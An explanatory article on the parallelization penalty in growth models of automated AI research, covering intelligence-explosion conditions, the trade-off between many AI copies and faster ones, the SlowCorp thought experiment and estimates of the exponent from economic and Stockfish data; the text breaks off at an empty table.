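# Parallelization penalties when scaling the number of AI researchers

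## What the parallelization penalty is

The parallelization penalty is the loss in output per researcher when more researchers work at the same time. A laboratory that doubles its staff usually makes discoveries faster, but less than twice as fast. Economists who model growth call this the "stepping on toes" effect. Many forecasts about artificial intelligence describe a time when AI systems do the work of AI researchers and one company can run hundreds of thousands of them at once. How much faster AI would then improve depends heavily on the size of the penalty.

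Manufacturing has a much milder version of the problem. A carmaker that builds a second factory identical to its first gets about twice as many cars, and the last car off the line is worth as much to its buyer as the first. Research differs because its product is knowledge, and nobody needs the same knowledge twice. If two teams at a company independently find the same trick for training a language model with half the computing power, the company saves no more on training than if one team had found it. The second team's result is useful mainly as a check on the first. Everyone can use a discovery without using it up, which makes a single discovery potentially very valuable and a second copy of it almost worthless.

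### Where the loss comes from

The loss has three sources: duplication, coordination cost and indivisible steps.

Duplication is effort spent finding what another researcher has found or is about to find. Researchers who have read the same papers tend to try the same promising ideas first, much as family members looking for lost car keys all start with the coat pockets because that is the obvious place.

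Coordination cost is the effort that goes into dividing work, communicating, reviewing and merging results. Six friends cooking dinner together spend part of the evening deciding who chops the onions and who needs the oven. Two cooks form one pair who must agree, six form 15 pairs, and twenty would form 190. AI companies already have this problem. According to The Decoder, human review of code has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

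An indivisible step must wait for an earlier result, and adding researchers does not shorten it. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) illustrates this with the old saying that nine women can't make a baby in a month. In AI research, long training runs are indivisible steps. Forethought, which also published Davidson and Houlden's paper, reports in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the main training phase of the most powerful systems keeps large data centres busy for several months. Anyone whose next experiment needs the finished model has to wait for it.

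Two other effects also make extra researchers less productive and are easily mistaken for part of the penalty. If a laboratory hires a hundred times more people but buys no more chips, each person can run fewer experiments. Easy discoveries also come first, so later ones take more work however many people are looking. Both effects are real and may be large, but a model that already includes them separately should not also use them to justify a heavier parallelization penalty.

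### The equation for progress

Davidson and Houlden begin from a standard equation in economics, one that belongs to the "semi-endogenous" family of growth models. In these models research drives technology forward, but each advance makes the next one harder, so a steady pace needs an ever larger research effort. The equation is:

g = c × A^(−β) × R^λ

- A is the level of the technology. For AI software, Davidson and Houlden count as a doubling of A any improvement that is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI in parallel.
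- g is the growth rate of A, meaning the proportion by which A rises in a given time.
- R is the research input, the amount of research going on at that moment.
- λ (lambda) is the parallelization exponent. A value of 1 means no penalty, and a lower value means a heavier one.
- β (beta) is the difficulty exponent, which sets how fast further progress gets harder as A advances.
- c is a constant that makes the units come out right.

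Davidson and Houlden put the absolute rate of improvement on the left and A^(1−β) on the right. Dividing both sides by A gives the version above.

Lambda measures how the pace of progress differs between a large and a small research effort at the same moment, while beta measures how the pace changes for the same research effort as the technology advances. Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions correspond to a lambda of 0.6 and a beta of 0.25. At those values, doubling research input makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. Doubling the technology level makes progress 16 percent slower if research input stays the same, and research input has to rise by about a third to restore the pace.

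Economists like this kind of model partly because it fits the twentieth century, when the number of researchers grew exponentially while economic growth stayed roughly constant. Forethought notes that many rival models struggle to explain this combination. The case for applying the model to AI software is weaker. Forethought describes most of its reasoning and evidence on this point as speculative or indirect, and lists the choice of formula among the more likely sources of a mistake that would overturn its analysis.

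### When progress accelerates

The ratio of the two exponents has its own name. The returns to software research, r, equal lambda divided by beta. This ratio decides whether progress speeds up or slows down once AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The derivation takes three lines:

1. Start from the equation for progress: g = c × A^(−β) × R^λ.
2. Better software lets the same chips run proportionally more AI researchers, so R = k × A, where k is a constant.
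3. Substitute: g = c × k^λ × A^(λ−β). The growth rate rises with A when λ is greater than β, which is to say when r is greater than 1.

If r is below 1, progress continues but each doubling of software takes longer than the one before. If r is exactly 1, software grows at a steady exponential rate. If r is above 1, the equation taken literally implies infinite progress in a finite time, which is unrealistic. Davidson and Houlden therefore add a ceiling on how good software can get, and let r fall towards zero as software approaches it.

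Forethought illustrates the same condition with a toy model in which AI researchers write papers, and enough papers double the efficiency of the software. Each doubling in efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers. The model starts with one researcher, who writes one paper a month, and the first doubling takes two papers. If each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (6, then 18), the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress slows. If each takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes 1.5 months, each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, and the whole infinite series finishes by month eight.

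The toy model has no parallelization penalty, so two AI researchers write exactly twice as many papers as one. Adding a penalty to the accelerating case slows growth, even though new ideas are no harder to find than before. With a lambda of 0.6, two researchers write about 1.5 times as many papers as one, each doubling takes almost exactly as long as the last, and the explosion becomes nearly steady growth. With a lambda of 0.4, they write 1.3 times as many, each doubling takes 14 percent longer than the one before, and the explosion fizzles.

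Published values of r depend on what the research input includes. In Davidson and Houlden's model, it combines researchers' thinking with the computing power used for experiments, and a further exponent, alpha, gives the weight of the thinking. Only the thinking grows when software improves on a fixed stock of chips, so their r is lambda times alpha divided by beta. With their alpha of 0.5, r is 1.2, whereas leaving alpha out would give 2.4. The formula reduces to lambda divided by beta if research needs only researchers.

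Forethought instead defines r as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of the cumulative research put into it. The two definitions agree when research input and technology both grow at steady rates. For g to stay constant in the equation, lambda times the growth rate of R (the gain from growing research) must equal beta times the growth rate of A (the loss from growing difficulty), so the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R equals lambda over beta. A researcher can therefore estimate r from two historical growth rates without knowing either exponent. But r alone does not determine the penalty, because an r of 1.2 is compatible with a lambda of 0.6 and a beta of 0.5, or with a lambda of 0.3 and a beta of 0.25.

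### What a given exponent does to the gain

The table shows how many times faster progress becomes when the number of researchers rises by a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000. Each entry is that factor raised to the power lambda.

| Parallelization exponent (λ) | 10 times more researchers | 100 times more | 1,000 times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 16 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 25 | 126 |
| 1 (no penalty) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

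The choice of exponent makes a modest difference at small scales. Ten times as many researchers give a speed-up of 2.5 at a lambda of 0.4 and 5 at 0.7. With 1,000 times as many, the two speed-ups differ by a factor of eight. To go ten times faster by adding people alone, a laboratory needs about 27 times as many researchers at a lambda of 0.7 and about 316 times as many at 0.4.

The table covers only the immediate gain, before better software feeds back into more researchers. It also assumes that everything else the researchers need grows along with them, though computing power may well not. In Davidson and Houlden's scenario, 30 times more AI researchers at a lambda of 0.6 would speed up progress 7.7 times if labour were the only input, but only 2.8 times with experimental compute held fixed. They also assume that each researcher thinks 30 times faster than a human, which is a different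 kind of gain from having more copies. Finally, a single exponent combines the effects of duplication, coordination overhead and indivisible steps, and the same value may not hold from ten researchers up to ten million.

The word "penalty" can also mislead, because writers often say "a penalty of 0.7" when they mean that lambda is 0.7. A larger number is then a milder penalty, and "a penalty of 1" is no penalty at all. Davidson and Houlden's footnote on lambda refers to an online model of AI progress that discusses the exponent under the heading "R&D parallelization penalty". Lambda is also not the share of output lost. Doubling the number of researchers lowers output per researcher by 19 percent at a lambda of 0.7, and by 34 percent at 0.4. Davidson and Houlden's headline parameter for "diminishing returns to parallel labour" has a median of 0.3, but this is a lambda of 0.6 multiplied by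 their alpha of 0.5, so it does not represent a heavier parallelization penalty than 0.6.

### Why the question became practical

The penalty for very large numbers of AI researchers was long a subject for thought experiments, but by September 2026 AI companies were describing something closer to the real case. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* recounts Anthropic's report that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing and testing code. Anthropic also estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

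OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines an intern as an AI that completes clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would keep an experienced human busy for a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

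If a workday of agent effort were worth as much as a staff member's workday, which is a generous assumption, total research effort would be 4.1 times what the people supply alone. Progress would then be 4.1 times as fast with no penalty, 2.7 times as fast at a lambda of 0.7, and 1.8 times as fast at 0.4. The true gain is probably smaller, because the agents need a lot of help. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI also expects research as a whole to speed up less than its measures of agent activity.

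Forethought estimated in 2025 that the computing power used to train a leading AI system was already enough to run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it afterwards, and that within a few years it would be enough to run many millions. At that scale, forecasts are very sensitive to lambda, and there is little evidence for any particular value. Davidson and Houlden, who use 0.6, write in a footnote that they are not aware of good evidence about lambda.

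## Separating more copies from faster thinking

An AI company can increase its research effort by running more copies of an AI researcher or by making each copy think faster. Serial speed is the speed at which one AI researcher thinks and works, as a multiple of human speed. The parallelization penalty comes from researchers working at the same time, so there is no obvious reason for faster thinking to incur it, yet some models apply the penalty exponent, lambda, to both the number of copies and serial speed. Two forecasters who agree that lambda is 0.4 can therefore get answers that differ by a factor of ten. The first choice in any estimate is which inputs the penalty applies to.

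### Two rules for the same workforce

Suppose a laboratory runs N times as many copies as before, each s times as fast. The pooled rule multiplies the two to get the total amount of thinking, then raises the total to the power lambda:

pooled speed-up = (s × N)^λ

The separate rule applies the exponent to the copies alone:

separate speed-up = s × N^λ

The separate rule follows if everything in the laboratory speeds up together by a factor of s. The researchers then do in one month exactly what they would have done in s months, including duplicating each other's work and waiting for each other. With N times as many researchers, the ordinary penalty applies, so progress at the original speed rises by a factor of N^λ. The speedup multiplies this by s, giving s × N^λ. In the equation for progress, R then counts researchers and s multiplies the constant c.

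The table takes 2,500 times the original amount of thinking and divides it between copies and speed in three ways.

| Workforce | Pooled, λ = 0.4 | Separate, λ = 0.4 | Pooled, λ = 0.7 | Separate, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 times the copies at the original speed | 23 | 23 | 239 | 239 |
| 50 times the copies at 50 times the speed | 23 | 239 | 239 | 773 |
| The original copies at 2,500 times the speed | 23 | 2,500 | 239 | 2,500 |

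With 50 times the copies at 50 times the speed, the separate rule gives about ten times the pooled answer at a lambda of 0.4 and about three times at 0.7. At a lambda of 0.4, switching from the pooled rule to the separate rule has exactly the same effect as keeping the pooled rule and raising lambda to 0.7. Lambda also matters less under the separate rule, because it applies only to the number of copies. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.7 multiplies the pooled answer by about ten and the separate answer by about three.

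The bottom row is awkward for the pooled rule. A laboratory with a single researcher has no colleagues whose work might be duplicated or need coordinating. If that researcher and all the equipment ran 2,500 times faster, a year's work would take three and a half hours, but the pooled rule at 0.4 allows only a 23-fold gain.

The separate rule has the opposite weakness, because faster thinking doesn't make experiments run faster. A training run that takes two months still takes two months, which would feel like more than eight years to a researcher working at 50 times human speed. If a tenth of a project consists of waiting like this, faster thinking can't make the whole project more than ten times faster. The supply of chips also limits the speedup, since a researcher who thinks 50 times faster on the same hardware has one fiftieth as much computing power for each hour of thought.

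While waiting for results, fast researchers might think harder about the next experiment, and they might also start other projects. A researcher running 50 projects at once is a lot like 50 researchers with one project each, so in that case most of the extra speed becomes extra parallel work, and the pooled rule is roughly right. The rule may still overstate the penalty a little, because a single researcher running 50 projects knows what they have already tried.

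The formula s^μ × N^λ, where μ is the exponent for speed, covers the whole range. The pooled rule sets μ equal to λ, and the separate rule sets it to 1. When experiments are scarce enough, even the pooled rule gives too high an estimate, as in Davidson and Houlden's scenario with experimental compute held fixed.

### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland try to estimate the combined gain from speed, numbers and quality without an equation. They ask readers to imagine three AI companies that use the same total computing power, measured in years of work by Nvidia's H100 chip.

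| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at the median of a leading AI company | What a leading company gets by hiring fast | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

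NormalCorp is a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after it has automated its research with 200,000 AI copies, each of which matches the best human researchers and works 50 times faster. A calendar year is like 50 years to the copies, so having 10 million chips for that year is like having 200,000 chips for 50 years. The 50-fold speed includes a factor of three because the copies work around the clock.

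Greenblatt uses SlowCorp to build an intuition about NormalCorp. SlowCorp has a fifth as many staff, none of them above the median, and they get a week where NormalCorp's staff get a year. He guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's entire output in at most about a tenth of its year. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is of the same kind, so he argues that AutomatedCorp should also be at least about ten times faster than NormalCorp. His best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be far slower than NormalCorp, but that AutomatedCorp would be barely faster, has to explain why extra labour stops mattering just above the level that human companies happen to have.

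Greenblatt's 20 is far below the separate rule's 239 or 773, mainly because the three companies have the same total computing power. Davidson and Houlden give thinking a weight of one half, which means taking the square root of the separate rule's answers. The results are 15 at a lambda of 0.4 and 28 at 0.7. The pooled rule at 0.4 also comes close to Greenblatt's figure, at 23, but this is a coincidence because the pooled rule penalizes speed, whereas Greenblatt's company is short of chips.

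### Objections to the thought experiment

One asymmetry Greenblatt accounts for is that the parallelization penalty may be worse when a company grows from 4,000 people to 200,000 than when it grows from 800 to 4,000. He therefore cuts SlowCorp's staff by a factor of only 5 while multiplying AutomatedCorp's by 50. That is about the same as assuming a lambda of 0.7 for the lower step and 0.3 for the upper one, since 5^0.7 is 3.1 and 50^0.3 is 3.2. This correction is strong, so the comparison doesn't depend on a mild penalty at large scale.

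He concedes more on time. People need a while to get started on anything, and a week is a very short time for research, so going from a week to a year may help more than going from a year to 50 years. He suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks to compensate. The quality comparison is also uneven, because SlowCorp loses its best researchers, who probably matter most, while AutomatedCorp mostly gains by bringing everyone else up to their level.

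Companies may have already balanced their spending between people and chips. They would then resemble a wheat farm with about the right amount of water, which would lose most of its crop with a hundredth of the water but gain very little with a hundred times as much. In that case, SlowCorp would do terribly and AutomatedCorp would do only a bit better than NormalCorp. Greenblatt doubts that AI companies are in this position. Researchers in 2025 had over ten million times as much computing power as at the time of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and extra computing power remained useful throughout that growth. Companies also can't pay to make their staff think faster, so there is no reason to expect that they have as much speed as they could use.

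Greenblatt also imagines aliens who think 50 times slower than humans and whose researchers are no better than our median ones. To them, a human company would be AutomatedCorp. They could use the farming argument to conclude that researchers like us would hardly speed things up, and they would be wrong if SlowCorp really is as limited as it looks. This is a good reply to the assumption that today's mix of labour and chips is special. It does not rebut direct evidence about how much extra labour helps, which Greenblatt says experiments varying the amount of labour could provide.

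One commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* also pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s per researcher and no established way to use them. It could not complete a normal training run, which takes longer than a week. Laboratories have tuned their methods to today's ratio of labour to compute, which changed gradually enough for the methods to keep up. If SlowCorp had always had these constraints, it would have developed training runs that finish in a day and automated much more of its experimentation. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, though the commenter could not guess by how much.

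I find this the most damaging objection to the figure of ten, because part of SlowCorp's failure comes from the sudden change, and AutomatedCorp would not get a corresponding gain. But AutomatedCorp's gain could still be large. It would also have to adapt, with only one chip per researcher to NormalCorp's 2,500, and the same commenter thought it would have ample thinking time to do so.

Another commenter argued that progress is limited by the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, which has not grown ten-million-fold. If ideas tested on small models don't carry over to large ones, even a huge and fast workforce has to wait for a few large training runs. Greenblatt replied that results from smaller experiments probably carry over to some extent, and that the automated researchers could aim at a smaller model. Using 1,000 times less training compute would set them back by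 a bit over four years of algorithmic progress, which he thought tolerable if progress had become much faster.

The commenter doubted the first point and asked whether anyone could have invented reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Greenblatt answered that a strong version of this view would imply that all past progress is irrelevant to larger future systems, yet developers still use transformers and other designs from much smaller ones. A third participant agreed that gains accumulate, but noted that many ideas that look promising at small scale fail at large scale, and guessed that developers usually test a new method within a factor of 100 of its final scale. Because only some knowledge carries over, AutomatedCorp would probably get less than the full value of its small-scale experiments, but nobody in the exchange had data on how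 much less.

A commenter who mostly accepted the argument suggested that a thousand AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over and would get harder to manage as their number grew, so a tenfold gain seemed likelier than a 20-fold one. Greenblatt replied that even with a harsh parallelization penalty (a lambda of 0.4), 50 times as many workers would be equivalent to a fivefold increase in speed, and that AutomatedCorp's researchers also get a 50-fold increase in speed. Most of the gain therefore comes from speed, which the penalty doesn't affect. That is true under the separate rule but not under the pooled one, which counts speed and copies equally.

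The most basic difficulty is that the thought experiment implicitly speeds up the chips' work along with the researchers'. A company with 50 years could spend five years on one training run, while the real company, with one calendar year, would have to finish the same run in about five weeks by spreading it over 50 times as many chips, which may not work. Greenblatt tells readers to ignore this advantage, but one commenter tried and found that it still dominated their intuition. Under the separate rule, this is the same assumption that experiments speed up with everything else, which is hard to set aside in a story about having 50 years.

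### Whether a plain speed-up should carry a penalty

The same disagreement came up earlier over Davidson's 2023 model of how quickly AI could go from automating a fifth of the economy's tasks to all of them. By default, that model raises research output to the power 0.7 before adding it to the running total of past research. *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* argued for a much heavier penalty, and a commenter on the review asked whether the model should include the exponent.

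The commenter's example was an AI that automates coding in a field where coding takes half of the research cycle. The number of researchers stays the same, but each works twice as fast. Nobody new is working in parallel, so there seems to be no reason for a parallelization penalty. The model would still apply one, reducing the doubling to a speed-up of 1.6 at a lambda of 0.7, or 1.3 at a lambda of 0.4.

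Another commenter made a similar point about giving each researcher a brilliant assistant. The reviewer replied that assistants would not stop rival companies from chasing the same discoveries, but accepted that assistants might speed up progress without changing the penalty, as in the separate rule. If two companies are duplicating each other's work and both become twice as fast, they waste the same share of their effort and finish in half the time.

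In his reply to the review, Davidson said he had often based his assumptions about investment growth on how quickly the research community could grow, without accounting for salaries rising as funding increases. When salaries rise, part of each extra dollar goes to higher pay instead of more research, which looks like a large parallelization penalty. The average quality of researchers also falls as a field expands, which further lowers the observed exponent. Neither effect applies to copies of an AI, so he expected their penalty to be smaller than the human one. He acknowledged that the penalty he used might still be too small.

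He also noticed that a heavy penalty can be an advantage for AI researchers, because AI systems, unlike humans, can trade numbers for speed by running fewer copies faster. Suppose a company's chips can supply ten times as much thinking as its human staff. Ten times as many copies at human speed would make progress 2.5 times as fast at a lambda of 0.4, and 5 times as fast at 0.7. Under the separate rule, a tenth as many copies at 100 times human speed would make progress 40 times as fast at 0.4 and 20 times as fast at 0.7. The gain is larger at 0.4, the heavier penalty, because cutting the number of researchers slows progress less when they were getting in each other's way.

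### Choosing between many slow copies and fewer fast ones

A laboratory with a fixed number of chips therefore has to decide how fast to run its copies. Under the separate rule, having k times as many copies gives a gain of k^λ, so making every copy s times faster is worth as much as having s^(1/λ) times as many copies. A 2.5-times speed-up is worth 9.9 times as many copies when λ is 0.4, and 3.7 times as many when λ is 0.7. Under the pooled rule it is worth only 2.5 times as many copies, whatever the value of λ, so a laboratory that believes the pooled rule should choose the speed that gets the most total thinking from its chips.

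The choice then depends on how much more compute a faster copy needs. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that a copy needs a fifth of an H100 at human speed and about ten H100s at 50 times human speed, so compute per copy rises in proportion to speed. The two million chips that their modeled company sets aside for running researchers could support 10 million copies at human speed or 200,000 at 50 times human speed. The fast workforce would be about ten times as productive at a lambda of 0.4 and about three times as productive at 0.7, and it would be more productive at any lambda below 1.

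But their calculation leaves out that a chip does the most work when it serves many copies at once, which makes each copy slower because it has to wait its turn. For current models, doubling the speed takes roughly four times as much computing power. If the same pattern holds a little further, a 2.5-times speed-up takes 6.25 times as much. A laboratory with a lambda of 0.4 would need 9.9 times as many copies to match that speed-up, so it should choose speed, and would progress 20 percent faster than if it had used the chips for copies. With a lambda of 0.7, it would need only 3.7 times as many copies, so it should choose copies, because choosing speed would make it 31 percent slower. The two options break even at a lambda of 0.5.

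Commercial prices for fast inference (running a trained model at higher speed for a higher fee) have to be converted to hourly costs before they can be compared with these figures. Providers usually charge by the token, the fragment of text that a model reads or writes, and a copy that runs 2.5 times faster also processes 2.5 times as many tokens an hour. At six times the normal price per token, one fast copy costs as much per hour as 15 ordinary ones, which is more than the speed is worth at a lambda of either 0.4 or 0.7. At twice the normal price, it costs as much as five ordinary copies, which is justified at 0.4 but not at 0.7. The price per token has to be below about 4 times the normal price to justify the speed at a lambda of 0.4, and below about 1.5 times at 0.7.

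All of this assumes that the fast copies don't spend most of the day waiting for experiments. If they do, a laboratory gets more from cheap, slow copies, whatever the value of lambda.

### Spending software gains on speed

The choice between speed and copies also changes the condition for accelerating progress. With software gains spent on more copies, the condition was a lambda greater than beta. Now suppose that the laboratory keeps the number of copies fixed and uses better software to make each one faster:

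1. Under the separate rule, the equation for progress is g = c × s × A^(−β) × N^λ.
2. Speed rises in proportion to the level of software, so s = k × A, where k is a constant, and N doesn't change.
3. Substitute: g = c × k × N^λ × A^(1−β). The growth rate rises with A when β is below 1.

Lambda no longer appears in the condition, though it still affects how fast progress is at the start. Take a laboratory with a lambda of 0.4 and a beta of 0.5. If it uses its software gains to run more copies, r is 0.8 and progress slows down, but if it uses them for speed, progress accelerates. Using only some of the gains for speed can be enough. When a share φ of each doubling of software goes into speed and the rest into copies, the growth rate is proportional to A raised to the power φ + (1 − φ)λ − β, which in this example is positive once φ exceeds one sixth.

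Forethought's toy model of researchers writing papers behaves the same way. At a lambda of 0.4, its explosion fizzled when the gains went into more researchers. If the gains instead go into speed, researchers who work twice as fast write twice as many papers, and each doubling again takes three quarters as long as the last.

The derivation assumes that everything research depends on, including experiments, speeds up together, and that each doubling of software can be converted into a doubling of speed. The conversion is plausible for improvements that let a model produce the same answer with fewer calculations, since fewer calculations take less time. It is less plausible for improvements that only let a chip serve more copies at once. If each doubling of speed required four times the computing power, a doubling of software would raise speed by only 41 percent, and the condition would become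 a beta below 0.5.

The assumption about experiments is harder to defend on a fixed stock of chips. If thinking has half the weight in research, as in Davidson and Houlden's model, and the penalty doesn't apply to speed, progress accelerates if this weight is greater than beta. With their beta of 0.25, r would be 2 if all the gains went into speed, compared with 1.2 if they all went into copies. A constant weight is still optimistic at very high speeds, because it implies that each doubling of thinking speed helps by the same proportion. If some experiments take a fixed amount of calendar time, the benefit of each doubling shrinks towards zero, so progress that accelerates at first can slow down again even though beta hasn't changed.

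## Estimating the penalty from growth and research spending data

Economists have spent decades estimating lambda from records of research spending, patents and productivity. Their estimates run from about 0.1 to well above 1. Much of this spread arises because research input and technology have usually grown steadily together, and data from steady growth contain almost no information about the penalty.

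### How the exponent entered growth theory

In Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, the growth rate is proportional to the amount of research, which corresponds to a lambda of 1 and a beta of 0, so doubling the number of researchers would permanently double the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the history of industrialised countries contradicts this prediction, because the number of researchers had risen enormously and growth had not sped up. In the United States, income per person grew by 1.75 percent a year from 1870 to 1929 and by 1.95 percent a year from 1950 to 1994 (Jones 2002, *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*). The equation for progress comes from Jones's 1995 paper, which modified Romer's model to fit this history.

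Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, explain that lambda should be below 1 because extra research at any one time "induces duplication that reduces the average productivity of R&D." Some duplication is accidental, as when two researchers independently find the same improvement to inkjet printing. Some is deliberate, as when companies race to patent a more powerful chip. Jones and Williams call both "stepping on toes". A company that directs all its AI copies has no reason to race against itself, so an exponent estimated for a whole economy may overstate the penalty inside one laboratory, though rival laboratories would still race each other.

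### Why steady growth hides the penalty

Suppose that throughout the available records, research input has grown by 4 percent a year and technology by 2 percent. Technology growth stays steady only if the gain from additional research cancels the loss from growing difficulty, so beta must be twice lambda. The growth rates don't determine either value separately, because a lambda of 0.4 with a beta of 0.8 fits them perfectly, and so does a lambda of 0.8 with a beta of 1.6.

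The two pairs lead to different results only when research input departs from its trend. The table shows what happens if research input suddenly rises 100-fold and then resumes growing 4 percent a year.

| | Heavy penalty, easier ideas (λ = 0.4, β = 0.8) | Light penalty, harder ideas (λ = 0.8, β = 1.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate before the jump | 2% a year | 2% a year |
| Growth rate just after the jump | 13% a year | 80% a year |
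| Technology after 1 year, compared with no jump | 1.1 times | 1.6 times |
| After 10 years | 2.1 times | 4.6 times |
| After 50 years | 5.5 times | 8.7 times |
| In the long run | 10 times | 10 times |

Both economies have the same long-run gain, 100 raised to the power r, because r is 0.5 in both. The exponents determine how soon they reach it. r is therefore enough to estimate the long-run effect of a larger research workforce, but a forecast of the next few years has to account for lambda.

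The same is true when progress accelerates. Two economies can both have an r of 1.2 while one has a lambda of 0.6 and the other a lambda of 0.3. If AI systems do all the research and both economies start from the same growth rate, the equation reaches infinity after a time proportional to 1/(λ − β). This takes twice as long in the second economy, where λ − β is 0.05 instead of 0.1. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition for explosive growth and then simulates an economy that fully automates software research and automates 5 percent of research elsewhere. The simulation reaches a singularity within six years, but a forecast date like this depends on the size of the exponents as well as on their ratio.

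### What Bloom and colleagues assumed

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) compares research effort with results across many industries and products, with lambda set to 1. For the American economy as a whole, this gives a beta of about 3.1 and an r of about 0.32, according to *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of estimation methods from the research organisation Epoch AI. Steady growth fixes only the ratio of lambda to beta, so a different lambda changes beta in proportion. Beta would be about 2.2 at a lambda of 0.7 and about 1.2 at a lambda of 0.4, with r almost unchanged.

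The assumption about lambda also affects how to read the study's most famous number. According to Jones's summary in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so output per researcher has fallen about 18-fold. With a lambda of 1, all of the fall comes from ideas getting harder to find. With a lambda of 0.7, ideas are 7.6 times harder to find, and crowding accounts for the remaining factor of 2.4. With a lambda of 0.4, those factors are 3.2 and 5.7. A forecaster who takes beta from this study and lambda from another will therefore get the wrong r unless they adjust beta to match.

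Growth data are even compatible with a penalty so severe that no fixed exponent describes it. Phil Trammell's *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* describes a family of models in which a larger population develops more products, so the research effort on each product stays the same and growth stays steady. In the first of these models, published by Young in 1998, ideas don't get harder to find, but progress on any one product rises only roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of researchers. Taken literally, this formula implies that going from 1,000 to 100,000 researchers speeds up progress by about 26 percent.

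Bloom and colleagues tried to rule out such models by showing that individual products also need ever more research. But Aghion and others have pointed out that entrepreneurs might replace a product when it becomes too hard to improve. Trammell thinks that rising difficulty explains most, but not all, of the fall in output per researcher, and he is reluctant to dismiss a view that many growth theorists hold.

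### Four ways to fit the equation

Erdil and colleagues compare four methods of estimating the equation for progress. The simplest is the ratio of historical growth rates, which gives only r.

The second method is linear regression. Taking logarithms of both sides of the equation makes it linear, so the logarithm of the growth rate rises by lambda for each unit increase in the logarithm of research input and falls by beta for each unit increase in the logarithm of technology. This method fails if technology stands still or declines, because the growth rate is then zero or negative and has no logarithm. American productivity, for example, declined between 1976 and 1983.

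The third method, maximum likelihood, adds random shocks to the equation and finds the exponents that make the recorded history most probable. It works best when there is plenty of data. The fourth, Bayesian inference, starts with a wide range of plausible values for each exponent and narrows it as far as the data allow, so it gives an answer even when there is only one observation.

Erdil and colleagues applied maximum likelihood to Bloom and colleagues' US data for 1948 to 2014. The measure of technology is total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain. The measure of research input is spending on intellectual property divided by the wages of college graduates. The best fit was a lambda of 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, which implies a 95 percent range from about −0.3 to 2.9. This range includes every value proposed for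 the penalty. When they refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, lambda was negative in 6 of them, which would mean that more research slows progress.

They attribute the difficulty of telling lambda and beta apart to the 0.974 correlation between research input and technology. By their rule of thumb, the 67 yearly observations are only as useful for separating the two as about 3 observations would be without that correlation. Estimating the equation takes at least four, because it has three unknown constants and a simple random shock.

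The estimate of r was far more precise, with a median of 0.251 and a standard error of 0.056 among the resampled fits with a positive lambda. But the test did not reject, at the usual significance level, the hypothesis that this measure of research input has no effect on productivity. The paper concluded that anyone who thinks more researchers drove American productivity growth needs other reasons to believe it. This doesn't mean that research is useless, since the spending series may miss much of the research that mattered.

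### A chess program and four other kinds of software

The survey's clearest estimate comes from Stockfish, a free chess program that developers have updated continually since 2013. Erdil and colleagues measured technology by the program's rating, counting a gain of about 99 points as a doubling of software efficiency. They measured research input by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out changes. The number of tests rose and fell without closely following the program's progress, which made it possible to separate the two exponents.

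The estimate of lambda was 0.392 with a standard error of 0.079, which gives a range of about 0.24 to 0.55. Beta was 0.476 and r was 0.825. As a check, two models were fitted to the first 80 percent of the data and used to predict the rest. The model with a free lambda did somewhat better than one in which testing had no effect, making the remaining data about 16 times as probable.

The result has two weaknesses. Developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, so some of the progress attributed to testing may come from the ideas. The research input is also the number of tests, not the number of developers. A lambda of 0.39 suggests that doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by about 31 percent, but the effect of doubling the number of developers while running the same number of tests is less clear.

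Stockfish also shows that the simplest method can give a very inaccurate estimate. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, so dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. The ratio of growth rates settles at r only after input and technology have grown steadily for a long time, and Stockfish had not reached that point.

The survey had only one overall rate of improvement for each of four other kinds of software, and it measured research input by the number of people publishing on the subject. The Bayesian estimates appear below, after the two maximum-likelihood ones. SAT solvers work out whether a logical formula can be true, and linear programming finds the best plan that satisfies a set of simple constraints.

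| Case | Measure of research input | Estimate of λ | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
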